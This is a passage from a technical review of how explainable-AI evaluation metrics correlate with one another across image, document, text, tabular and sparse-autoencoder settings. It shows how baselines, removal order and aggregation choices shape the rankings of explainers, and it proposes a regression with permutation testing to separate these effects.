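A correlation of 0.5 observed across 12 explainers has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.83, and even for an observed correlation of 0.9, the interval is 0.67 to 0.97. With the 17 explainers in LATEC, the interval around 0.5 is still 0.03 to 0.79. Narrowing it to between 0.29 and 0.66 would take about 64 explainers.

These intervals assume that the explainers are independent, but they are not. Five of the nine real explainers used by Stassin and colleagues are variants of class activation mapping, and three are gradient methods. Klein and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient×input received very similar ranks, although their formulas differ. Adding another variant of an explainer already in the table provides little new information.

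The explainers also differ largely in how coarse their maps are. Gevaert and colleagues found this on medium and large images, where Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did well on some metrics and finer-grained explainers did well on others. Vandersmissen and Oramas tested the effect of coarseness by blurring the maps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method. Blurring raised SmoothGrad's insertion area from 0.39 to 0.57 but made its deletion score slightly worse. It also lowered SmoothGrad's ROAD score, for which lower is better, from 0.45 to 0.19, moving it from last to third among the eight explainers.

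Blurring changed only the grain of the maps, but it shifted some metrics' scores greatly and in different directions. Two metrics that give coarse maps better scores will therefore correlate across a mix of coarse and fine explainers, whatever else they measure. Computing the correlations separately for coarse and fine explainers would remove much of this effect but leave only about half a dozen rows in each matrix.

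Twelve explainers are enough to identify near-duplicate metrics such as sparseness and entropy, whose rankings differed by at most two pairs of explainers in three separate settings. They are also enough to show that a metric's ranking can depend heavily on the baseline. But they are too few to distinguish unrelated metrics from moderately related ones, and most correlations between families fall in that range.

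## Correlation matrices for text, tables and documents

If correlations between metrics depend on how the metrics remove features, the patterns found in images may not carry over to other data. Researchers remove a pixel from an image by painting over it. They remove a word from a text by deleting it or replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder that many language models learn during training. In a table, they replace a column's value with an average or add noise to it.

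### Seventeen metrics on documents

*DocXEval*, by Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, scores 13 explainers with 17 metrics on scanned forms, receipts, letters and reports. It uses eight datasets and four models across three tasks: classifying a document, labelling each word (for example, as part of an address), and answering questions about a page. BERT and RoBERTa read only text, LiLT also uses the page layout, and LayoutLMv3 adds the page image. Seven of the explainers work backwards through the network, four change the input, and two use the model's attention weights.

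All explanations cover the same units, whole words and patches of the page image. To choose baseline values, Saifullah and colleagues replaced 10% to 80% of the features at random and kept the values that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every baseline removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from inputs unlike the training data. But a baseline may also cause only a small drop because it leaves information in place, as blur can in images.

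For each of the 32 combinations of dataset and model, they ranked the explainers by their average score on each metric. They then computed Spearman correlations between the metrics' rankings across all combinations, which measure how much the metrics agree about explainers. With 13 explainers, there are up to 416 rows, but the rows are not independent because the same explainers recur.

| Faithfulness metrics | Correlation with the other faithfulness metrics |
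|---|---|
| AOPC, ABPC, sufficiency, faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation | Strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-n | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity, monotonicity | None |

ABPC is the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves. Sufficiency here starts from an empty document and adds features back, most relevant first. Sensitivity-n removes random subsets of features and takes the squared difference between the subset's total attribution and the drop in output. The pattern was similar for each task.

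### What the agreeing metrics share

The five metrics that agree all use the same baseline values. Three of them (AOPC, sufficiency and ABPC) are also computed from the same two curves, MoRF and LeRF, since this form of sufficiency is equivalent to LeRF removal. Suppose the model's output starts at 0.9 and averages 0.3 during MoRF removal and 0.7 during LeRF removal. AOPC is then 0.6, sufficiency (as a loss of output) is 0.2, and ABPC is 0.4, which is AOPC minus sufficiency. Even if AOPC and sufficiency were uncorrelated and had equal variance across explainers, each would have a correlation of about 0.7 with ABPC in absolute value.

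Faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation both use Pearson's coefficient as their summary statistic. Faithfulness estimate removes one feature at a time, while faithfulness correlation removes random subsets containing 20%, 40% or 60% of the features.

The correlations between these two groups are better evidence for the property account, because the groups differ in how they remove features and summarise the results. The five metrics also cover all three of Shanklin and colleagues' categories of faithfulness test. On documents, these differences seem to have little effect on the ranking of explainers.

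The shared baseline could still explain some of the agreement, because the explainers that need a baseline use the same one as the metrics. Feature ablation scores each word by how much the output drops when the baseline replaces it. Faithfulness estimate correlates attributions with those same drops, so feature ablation should score close to 1 almost by definition. Occlusion works similarly with a sliding window, and *DocXEval* ranks it as the most faithful explainer overall. The shared baseline can't explain all of the agreement, since raw attention uses no baseline and also ranks near the top. Recomputing the metrics with different baseline values would show how much of the agreement remains.

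Saifullah and colleagues suggest that agreement among the faithfulness metrics can increase confidence in their results. But Klein and colleagues warn that choosing only metrics with similar mechanisms can bias a study, and three metrics calculated from two curves are a clear example of such metrics.

The aggregation rule can distort sensitivity-n scores. Sensitivity-n uses the same baseline and kind of random subsets as faithfulness correlation, but it measures the squared difference between the summed attributions and the change in output instead of Pearson's coefficient. This difference depends on the size of the attributions, and *DocXEval* scales down the attributions of words that span several tokens. If three tokens of one word each contribute 0.1 to the output, the word's attribution becomes 0.1, although removing the word lowers the output by 0.3. Sensitivity-n then records an error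 even though the original attributions were correct. Saifullah and colleagues avoid this problem for another metric, completeness, by using the raw attributions.

Monotonicity correlation resembles faithfulness estimate, because both correlate a feature's attribution with the effect of replacing the feature. But monotonicity correlation ignores the signs of the attribution and the effect, so it treats a word that counts against the prediction like one that supports it. This may be why the two metrics correlate only weakly.

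### Zero correlation and unreliable metrics

*DocXEval* calls infidelity and monotonicity unreliable. Neither correlates with the other metrics, and statistical tests could distinguish few or none of the explainers on either one.

The link is convincing for monotonicity. The test adds features back to the document 1% at a time, in about 100 steps, and the score is 1 if the output rises at every step and 0 otherwise. If each step independently had a 95% chance of raising the output, only 0.6% of documents would score 1. Nearly every explainer therefore scores close to zero, which leaves almost no variation to correlate.

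Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to every explainer except the two that use attention. In *DocXEval*'s formula, each perturbation moves the whole input close to the baseline and adds a little noise. Every feature changes at once, so the metric mostly checks whether the attributions predict one total change and hardly tests which words matter. However, the study's overview of metrics lists infidelity as needing no baseline, which would better fit a perturbation that adds noise to the original input. Under either description, infidelity is the only faithfulness metric in the study that does not replace selected words and patches with baseline values. This difference could produce a correlation near zero even if the scores were perfectly repeatable.

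A metric that can't distinguish between explainers can't correlate with other metrics, but low correlation alone doesn't show that a metric is failing. Monotonicity correlation has almost no relationship with most of the other metrics, yet it clearly separates explainers, with occlusion and feature ablation scoring much better than the rest. Infidelity differs only slightly between explainers, and rerunning it with new noise would show whether those differences are repeatable.

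### Complexity metrics that disagree

Entropy and sparseness ranked explainers almost identically on images, but the metrics agreed less on documents. There, the pairwise correlations among entropy, sparseness and a third complexity metric, the number of features with a non-negligible share of the attribution, were only 0.54 to 0.66.

The third metric counts a feature if it has more than 0.001 of the total attribution. In a document with 2,000 features, a perfectly even explanation gives each feature 0.0005, so the count is zero and the most complex explanation possible gets the best score. The threshold cannot explain the moderate correlation between entropy and sparseness, since neither metric uses one. Noise may partly explain it, because most explainers were statistically indistinguishable on sparseness.

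Effective complexity removes the least relevant features first and records how many remain when the output changes noticeably. It correlates very weakly with entropy and sparseness, and not at all with the count. Saifullah and colleagues attribute this to its use of changed inputs, whereas the other three metrics are computed from the attributions alone. Here, metrics with the same property label fall into separate groups according to how they are computed.

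If effective complexity groups with metrics that use a similar procedure, it should correlate with sufficiency and ABPC, which also use LeRF inputs. *DocXEval* does not report these correlations because it presents separate matrices for faithfulness and complexity, but readers can compute them from the public average scores for every dataset, model and explainer.

### Text classifiers

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested six metrics on two sets of movie reviews and one of news articles. They compared explanations from LIME, word omission, gradients and Integrated Gradients with random scores for the same text. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which a metric prefers the explainer's version. They used 8,000 pairs for each dataset and model and reported these averages:

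| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity, as a correlation | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Fraction of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric scores far below 50% because removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0 and tie. Monotonicity does well here because it is computed as a correlation, not as the all-or-nothing score used in *DocXEval*. Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about "monotonicity" because they aggregate it differently.

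Chan and colleagues do not report a correlation matrix, and diagnosticity cannot replace one. If there are no ties, comprehensiveness and sufficiency could have these diagnosticity scores for BERT while agreeing on anywhere from 50% to 97% of the pairs. Each pair also includes a random explanation, so the test does not show how the metrics rank real explainers. In one example sentence, sufficiency and the fraction of words removed rank five of the six pairs of explainers in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's τ of −0.67. They chose that sentence to illustrate a conflict, so it is not evidence of a typical correlation.

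How a metric removes words also affects its diagnosticity. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) replaced all-or-nothing removal with a softer version. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

### Tabular classifiers

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on one synthetic and four real datasets. They explained small neural networks and linear models with Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP. Each explainer used four kinds of reference: column medians, a sample of training rows, the nearest rows, and rows from the opposite class.

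PGI adds noise to the most important columns. The ablation metric perturbs columns in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The third metric, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of one explainer's set of explanations with those of the other explainers' sets, and gives the best score to the set most similar to the rest. Barr and colleagues conclude that the metrics show little consensus on faithfulness.

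Bottleneck distance measures how typical an explanation is, not whether it is faithful. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that if most candidate explanations are poor, the one it ranks best will probably be poor too. Its disagreement with the other two metrics is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness metrics disagree.

In Barr and colleagues' table of the best explanations, PGI and ablation have the same top three in the same order on all five datasets. With 12 candidates, a match on a single dataset would happen by chance about once in 1,320 tries. But they also report discrepancies between the two metrics' full rankings. Both results can be true if the metrics disagree only about weaker explanations, but the table may also contain an error, since the published totals for the four references add up to 46 and the table has 45 entries.

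Barr and colleagues separated PGI and ablation more clearly in an experiment where the correct explanations were known. They took correct explanations of a linear model and shuffled a growing share of them between rows. The ablation score worsened steadily, as it should, but PGI did not. PGI's ranking of references also depended on its settings. On a spam dataset, opposite-class references ranked first when PGI perturbed up to 11 columns, training rows when it perturbed 12 to 41, and medians when it perturbed more. Changing the kind of noise also changed the ranking.

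### Language models' stated reasoning

Researchers also measure whether the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer is faithful. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses three metrics for how much the model's answer varies after an intervention, including the change in probability and the change in log probability. Across individual outputs, every pair of metrics had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.67, and those two had Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 1.00 with each other.

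The two metrics can disagree. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 is larger in probability than a fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but smaller in log probability. The metrics agreed closely in this study, so the choice between them made little difference. However, both summarise the same interventions, so the correlations do not show whether different ways of testing the reasoning would agree.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

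A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing something a person can recognise. Researchers often explain a feature with a short written description, then test the description by asking another language model to use it to predict where the feature will be active.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares several such tests with simulation, in which a model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. These are the Spearman correlations with simulation on 100 features:

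| Test | Llama runs the simulation | Claude runs the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing: does the highlighted token activate the feature? | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection: does anything in the excerpt activate it? | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Fuzzing and simulation both test explanations on particular tokens, which may be why their scores agree most. Llama ran the fuzzing and detection tests, so using it for simulation too could have produced agreement through shared errors. The correlations rose when Claude replaced Llama for simulation, which suggests that the shared model was not the main reason for the agreement.

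Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, assess features without written descriptions. Their evaluators see four excerpts that activate a feature and one that does not, and must find the odd one out. Across 56 features, Claude's accuracy correlated at 0.84 with that of humans doing the same task. A metric based on a different task, measuring whether activating excerpts had similar embeddings (numerical summaries of their content), correlated with human accuracy at only 0.48.

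Scores from the larger language models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, slightly more than with human scores. The models may share biases, but the difference may also arise because the human scores were noisier. An accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points with 15 prompts, roughly the number a human saw for each feature, and about 5 points with the 100 prompts given to each model.

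Other metrics score a whole autoencoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 between metrics when ranking four very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 when ranking four similar ones. The metrics may still measure the same thing, because correlations fall when real differences are small relative to noise. Two metrics that measure the same thing correlate at 0.9 if real differences have nine times the variance of the noise, but at 0.1 if they have one ninth of the noise variance. Among the similar autoencoders, only seven of 34 metrics detected differences between designs beyond chance.

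Chanin also found a fault shared by two metrics that switch off features and measure the effect on small classifiers. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as though training made the autoencoders worse. A shared fault like this can make metrics agree even when they don't measure quality.

### Pairs that agree across data types

Only images and documents can be compared directly, because the text and tabular studies used few of the same metrics or gave no coefficients for them. The image results below come from Stassin and colleagues, except for the insertion result, which comes from Vandersmissen and Oramas. All concern the ranking of explainers.

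| Pair of metrics | Images | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity | Nearly identical rankings | Similar rankings |
| Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate | Strong on ImageNet, not significant on CIFAR-10 | Strong |
| Entropy and sparseness | Nearly identical rankings | Moderate |
| Deletion and faithfulness correlation | Not consistently significant | Strong |
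| Deletion and insertion (called sufficiency for documents) | −0.62 | Strong |

The reversal in the last row probably comes more from the units of explanation than from the type of data. The image study mixed coarse and fine maps, and blurring improved insertion scores but not deletion scores. *DocXEval* converts every explanation to the same words and patches before scoring, which removes most of the difference in resolution. Converting image explanations to common patches would test this. If deletion and insertion then agree, their conflict on images comes mainly from resolution.

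Infidelity does not correlate consistently with other metrics. It correlates with none of them on documents, but moderately with Selbæk and Hammer's predictor-based metric on tables. However, Selbæk and Hammer added small amounts of noise to the original input, while the formula in *DocXEval* moves the whole input towards the baseline, so we can't tell from these two results whether the type of data makes a difference.

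## Separating the property measured from the implementation

The metrics in a correlation matrix usually differ in several ways at once, so a low correlation doesn't show which difference caused it. Researchers can find out by changing one implementation choice while keeping the rest of the metric fixed. Most of these experiments change the baseline value in deletion and insertion tests.

### Each baseline value has its own best ranking

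*Back to the Baseline* begins with a mathematical argument about linear models such as the loan model. If feature i has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, replacing it with a baseline value cᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ)

regardless of which other features are already gone. The area under the deletion curve is smallest when the largest drops come first, because an early drop lowers every later point on the curve.

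With a baseline of zero, the drop is wᵢxᵢ. Gradient×input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, and RISE (which averages the model's output over random masks) all rank the features of a linear model by this product, so they tie for the best deletion score. Likewise, for any other fixed baseline, the best ranking is the one Integrated Gradients gives with that baseline as its reference, as in the loan example.

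A second proof concerns a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. The output then changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. *Back to the Baseline* concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank features by wᵢ, get the best deletion score, but this has the sign wrong. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the features with the largest weights should be removed last. In the loan model, following the gradient's order (income, savings, years) raises the average score from 18 to 19.5, 20.5 and then 21. The reverse order raises it to 18.5, 19.5 and then 21, which gives a smaller area and so a better deletion score. The gradient's ranking is the worst possible one here, and would be the best only if the noise were subtracted. The main claim still holds, because zeros and added noise have different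 best rankings.

### Eleven baselines on one network

*Back to the Baseline* tested more than 15 explainers of a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with 11 baselines. These included constant colours, random noise, the image's average colour, and versions of the image with shuffled pixels or scrambled spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. The paper plots these rankings but gives no rank correlations, so the size of the change can't be compared with the τ values below 0.2 that Stassin and colleagues found for pixel flipping.

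*Back to the Baseline* suggests that the insertion rankings may be stable because the score comes mostly from out-of-distribution images, which are unlike anything the network learned from. The stability may therefore not show that insertion measures a property of the explainer that is independent of the baseline. The paper measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, with a large distance indicating an out-of-distribution image. About 80% of the insertion score came from such images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

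Insertion starts from baseline values alone, so an explainer does well if its first few pixels quickly make the image resemble the network's training images. This may favour the same explainers whatever the baseline is. If so, the versions of insertion agree because they share a starting condition, which is itself an implementation choice. The 80% figure doesn't prove this, because a ranking computed on images unlike the training data could still be correct. With nine baselines and 6,000 explanations, the insertion ranking was also less stable on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, than on the ResNet. The transformer's deletion ranking was again unstable.

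### A baseline fitted to the model

*Back to the Baseline* proposes that a baseline should remove the information in a region and keep the image similar to the training data. None of the 11 baselines did both well. Those that lowered the network's outputs most also produced the images least like the training data. The network assigned confident labels to some images made up entirely of baseline values, so a colour that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for the network.

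The proposed remedy is to compute a baseline image for each network. An optimizer searches for an image that brings all activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the last layer receives no evidence for any class. To keep the image fairly natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. This baseline removed information more efficiently than existing baselines while staying closer to the training data.

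This success is partly a result of how the two properties are measured. Information removal is measured from the network's outputs, which contain only the last layer's constants when the activations are zero. Zero activations also limit the distance to the nearest training image, because that distance is measured between activations. The paper doesn't test whether the new baseline makes the rankings of explainers more stable or more accurate, which is information a correlation study would need.

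The remedy has other limits. *Back to the Baseline* acknowledges that the optimizer may not find the best image. Nine networks produced very different baseline images, so comparing networks would also mean comparing baselines. The search also evaluates only the complete baseline image, whereas a deletion test places pieces of it next to pieces of a photograph, where they may not be neutral.

An alternative is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *Back to the Baseline* rejects it because the new content depends on the rest of the image. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly highlights that snow. If the test removes some of the snow, the inpainting model paints more, and the network's output hardly changes.

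### Changing the replacement and the removal order together

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) take a more favourable view of inpainting in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They combined five ways to fill the removed regions, four numbers of regions per image (from 25 to 5,000), and two ResNet-50 networks with different training, giving 40 set-ups. In each, they ranked six explainers and a random order on 100 ImageNet images.

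MoRF produced 17 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and LeRF produced 23. These counts don't show how far the rankings moved, since swapping two neighbours counts as a new ranking. An example with three of the explainers shows a larger change:

| Removal order | Filled with parts of training images | Filled by a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
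| LeRF | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Changing only the filling or only the removal order moves Integrated Gradients between first and last place, which gives a Kendall's τ of −0.33. Changing both restores the original ranking. Blücher and colleagues chose this example to illustrate disagreement, but they also explain why filling and removal order interact.

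R is the average area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, when regions are removed in random order. MoRF can improve on a random order by at most R, and LeRF by at most 1 − R. When a diffusion model fills the gaps, the network recognises the image for longer, so R is high and MoRF has a wide range in which to separate good explainers from bad ones. When parts of other photographs fill the gaps, the output falls quickly, so R is low and LeRF has the wider range. Across the 40 set-ups, the spread between explainers' curves correlated with R at 0.88 for MoRF and −0.92 for LeRF.

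Blücher and colleagues also used correlations to measure how well each choice predicted the similarity between a set-up's ranking and the most common ranking. Sorting the set-ups at random gave correlations that varied by about 0.16 around zero.

| Predictor | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Type of filling | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Network | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| R | 0.79 | 0.45 |

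The figures for type of filling are somewhat inflated, because fillings have no natural order and Blücher and colleagues kept the highest correlation from all possible orders. The number of regions therefore seems to matter at least as much as the filling. A coding sheet that records the baseline value but not the patch size would omit one of the largest influences on these rankings.

### What subtracting the two curves can fix

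To reduce the disagreement, Blücher and colleagues subtract the MoRF area from the LeRF area to get the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the same idea as ABPC in *DocXEval*. The gain over random is R minus the MoRF area in one test and the LeRF area minus R in the other, so R cancels when the two gains are added. SRG gave only seven different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and only neighbouring, low-ranked explainers changed places.

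The set-up strongly affected LRP's results. The published variance of LRP's gain over random was 0.0110 for MoRF and 0.0128 for LeRF, but the variance of the sum of the two gains was only 0.0005, which implies a correlation of about −0.98 between the gains. A set-up that made LRP look better on one test made it look worse on the other by almost the same amount, so nearly all of this variation came from the implementation.

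*Back to the Baseline* tested SRG more widely, with 12 explainers and 10 baselines, and found that the ranking of explainers still depended on the baseline. The paper suggests that Blücher and colleagues hadn't included baselines that remove enough information. The larger number of explainers also left more room for the ranking to change.

More fundamentally, SRG can't remove every effect of the baseline because subtracting the curves removes an effect that changes the two gains in opposite directions, but keeps a bias towards one explainer that both tests share. In the loan model, MoRF and LeRF always rank attributions alike, so their difference does too. SRG therefore gives the better score to 6, 8, 4 with a baseline of zero and to 3, 1, 2 with averages, just as AOPC does.

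Blücher and colleagues measured this bias for Shapley values by using the same four fillings in the explainer and the metric. Across eight comparisons (SRG and MoRF scores for each filling), the explainer with the matching filling came first in six and a very close second in the other two. For example, when the metric used a simple inpainting algorithm, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same algorithm and 0.40 with the dataset's mean colour. The mismatched version still beat LRP, the best of the other explainers, which scored 0.35. Matching the filling therefore gave an advantage in this experiment, but not enough to change which type of explainer won.

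### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, varied how they filled in removed pixels, the order of removal, and whether they retrained the network. Some researchers retrain the network on images with pixels removed in the same way, so that the altered images resemble its training data. But when a constant colour replaces the pixels, the shape of the removed region may reveal the class. A network that Rong and colleagues trained only on these shapes classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

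When an object's pixels are removed, a retrained network can stay accurate by using the outline they leave. Under MoRF, which removes the most relevant pixels first, a good explanation should make accuracy fall, so an explainer is penalised for finding the object. To make the gap harder to detect, Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. They give each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12, then add a little noise. ROAD is based on this way of filling in pixels.

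They ranked eight explainers at each percentage of removed pixels and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings:

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Neighbour-based filling |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

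Replacing the mean colour with the new filling raised every correlation by at least 0.57. With the mean colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants under MoRF and the best under LeRF. With the new filling, it was the best under both. A researcher who used only the mean colour would have concluded that MoRF and LeRF measure unrelated properties.

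Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage through the shape of the gap may cause much of the inconsistency. But the correlation between MoRF and LeRF rose almost as much without retraining, when the network could not learn what the shapes meant. In that case, the inconsistency more likely arose because images with grey holes were unlike those the network was trained on.

The eight explainers were also closely related, consisting of Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three variants of each. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) later tested eight more varied explainers on six network architectures and four datasets. ROAD was no better there than simple baselines at producing consistent rankings. The rankings changed with the network, the dataset and the removal order. They were very consistent across saved versions of one network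 from the same training run, so testing several such versions is a poor substitute for testing different networks.

### Normalizing scores across models

The highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking of features can achieve depend on the model, so the same score can be good for one model and bad for another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin et al., 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

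The loan applicant's AOPC depends heavily on the baseline. Across all possible orders, it ranges from 8 to 10 with a baseline of zero and from 2.5 to 3.5 with a baseline of averages.

| Attribution and baseline | AOPC | Normalized AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 4 with zeros | 10 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 with zeros | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| 6, 8, 4 with averages | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 3, 1, 2 with averages | 3.5 | 1 |

The raw score of 3.5 is the best possible in its range, while the higher score of 8.5 is near the bottom of its own range. Edin and colleagues report that normalization can radically change such comparisons between models, which casts doubt on the conclusions of earlier studies. Researchers can still compare explainers within one model. In the table, normalization keeps the two attributions in the same order under each baseline, so the disagreement remains.

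Whether normalization changes a correlation matrix depends on what the rows are. If they are explainers scored on a single image, normalization preserves each metric's ranking and therefore every rank correlation. If they are images or a mixture of models, it can change the correlations considerably. Rescaling each image separately could also remove some of the influence of its starting output. That influence makes deletion tests correlate across images for reasons unrelated to the explanations. The drawback is that finding the limits takes much more computation as columns are added, since three columns have only six possible orders but ten have more than 3.6 million.

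### Crossing properties with implementation choices

All these experiments test only faithfulness metrics, so they can't show whether a shared implementation makes metrics agree more than a shared property does. That comparison needs metrics for at least two properties, built with the same implementation choices. A fully crossed design with two properties, two baselines and two aggregation rules has eight metrics.

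One possible design has eight metrics, four for faithfulness and four for robustness. Each replaces random patches of an image with either black or blur, and takes either the mean or the maximum over many draws. The faithfulness metrics measure the gap between the patches' total attribution and the change in the model's output, while the robustness metrics measure how far the explanation moves. Lower is better for all eight, so none needs its sign reversed. Each metric should have its own random draws, to avoid shared errors.

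Suppose any two metrics correlate at 0.05 to begin with. Sharing a property adds 0.3, sharing a baseline adds 0.2, and sharing an aggregation rule adds 0.1. The eight metrics form 28 pairs:

| What the pair shares | Number of pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Property and baseline | 4 | 0.55 |
| Property and aggregation | 4 | 0.45 |
| Property only | 4 | 0.35 |
| Baseline and aggregation | 4 | 0.35 |
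| Baseline only | 4 | 0.25 |
| Aggregation only | 4 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 4 | 0.05 |

Pairs of metrics that measure the same property have an average correlation of 0.45, and other pairs average 0.20. The difference of 0.25 is smaller than the true effect of 0.3 because the other pairs share implementation choices more often, which raises their correlations. Only a third of same-property pairs share a baseline, compared with half of the other pairs, and the same fractions apply to aggregation. The fractions differ because no two distinct metrics can share the same property, baseline and aggregation.

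This distortion is worse for smaller effects. Pairs with the same aggregation rule average 0.317 and the rest average 0.300, so a true effect of 0.1 shows up as a difference of only 0.017. A researcher who compared only these averages would probably conclude that the aggregation rule doesn't matter.

### Regressing the correlations on what each pair shares

A regression avoids the distortion by estimating all three effects at once:

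correlation = b₀ + b₁ × same property + b₂ × same baseline + b₃ × same aggregation

Each pair of metrics is one observation, and each indicator is 1 if the pair shares that characteristic and 0 if it doesn't. The regression recovers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 exactly in this example. The 0.3 comes from the table, where sharing a property always raises the correlation of an otherwise similar pair by that amount, from 0.25 to 0.55, from 0.15 to 0.45, and from 0.05 to 0.35.

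The usual significance test for a regression would be misleading here. It treats the 28 pairs as independent, but each metric belongs to seven of them, so one noisy metric lowers seven correlations at once. A permutation test takes this into account:

1. Fit the regression and record the coefficients.
2. Shuffle the metrics' names on the correlation matrix, moving each metric's row and column together, and leave the indicators unchanged.
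3. Fit the regression again, and repeat for many shuffles.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a coefficient at least as large as the original.

Eight metrics can be shuffled in 40,320 ways. In this example, only 16 of those shuffles give a property coefficient of 0.3 or more, so p is 0.0004 for the property and, by the same method, 0.029 for the baseline. For aggregation, p is at least 0.057 even though the effect is real and the data contain no noise, because any shuffle that lines up the aggregation labels with the true properties or baselines gives a coefficient of at least 0.1. Eight metrics are enough to detect the largest effect but not the smallest. Some versions of the test remove the influence of the other indicators before shuffling, which makes it easier to test one effect when others are larger.

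The regression also assumes that the effects of shared choices are additive, which is not true in the example from Blücher and colleagues. Two tests that share only the filling or only the removal order have a τ of −0.33, while tests that share neither have a τ of 1. A regression on those four tests gives a coefficient of −1.33 for each shared choice, which would imply that making tests more similar makes them disagree. Agreement depends on the combination of filling and removal order, so the analyst needs an indicator for that combination or a measured characteristic such as R.

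The main difficulty is that the characteristics of existing metrics rarely vary independently. Complexity metrics, for example, have no baseline value, and a regression can't separate their shared property from their shared formulas. The regression will also underestimate the effect of sharing a property if the noisiest metrics all measure faithfulness, unless the analyst first corrects the correlations for reliability.

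### A precedent from 56 AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this kind of regression to language model benchmarks. Their score table has 53 models as rows and 56 benchmarks as columns. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels for the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that hardly distinguished between models and four whose rankings depended on how models formatted their answers, then compared pairs of benchmarks that shared a label with pairs that didn't.

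Model rankings on capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly across concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them. Rankings on safety benchmarks often correlated weakly even when the benchmarks had the same label. A label such as bias may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues don't treat the weak correlations as proof that the safety benchmarks are bad. Faithfulness may also cover several things, so weak correlations between faithfulness metrics don't prove that the metrics are bad either.

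They then tested whether benchmarks group by how they score answers. Some are multiple-choice, some compare a free response with an exact answer, and some ask another language model to judge the response. For benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal, they regressed the pairwise correlations on shared concept and shared format, and used a permutation test:

| How format was coded | Effect of shared concept | Effect of shared format |
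|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.138 (p = 0.003) | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) |
| Judged by a language model, or not | −0.058 (p = 0.998) | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) |

Format was the stronger predictor both times, but the effect of concept disappeared when format had two categories instead of three. The two-way coding puts multiple-choice and exact-match benchmarks in one category. Rankings on these benchmarks tend to be similar even when the concepts differ, so format probably explains agreement that concept partly explained under the three-way coding. An analyst of explanation metrics must similarly decide whether black and grey pixels count as one baseline or two, and should report the results under both codings.

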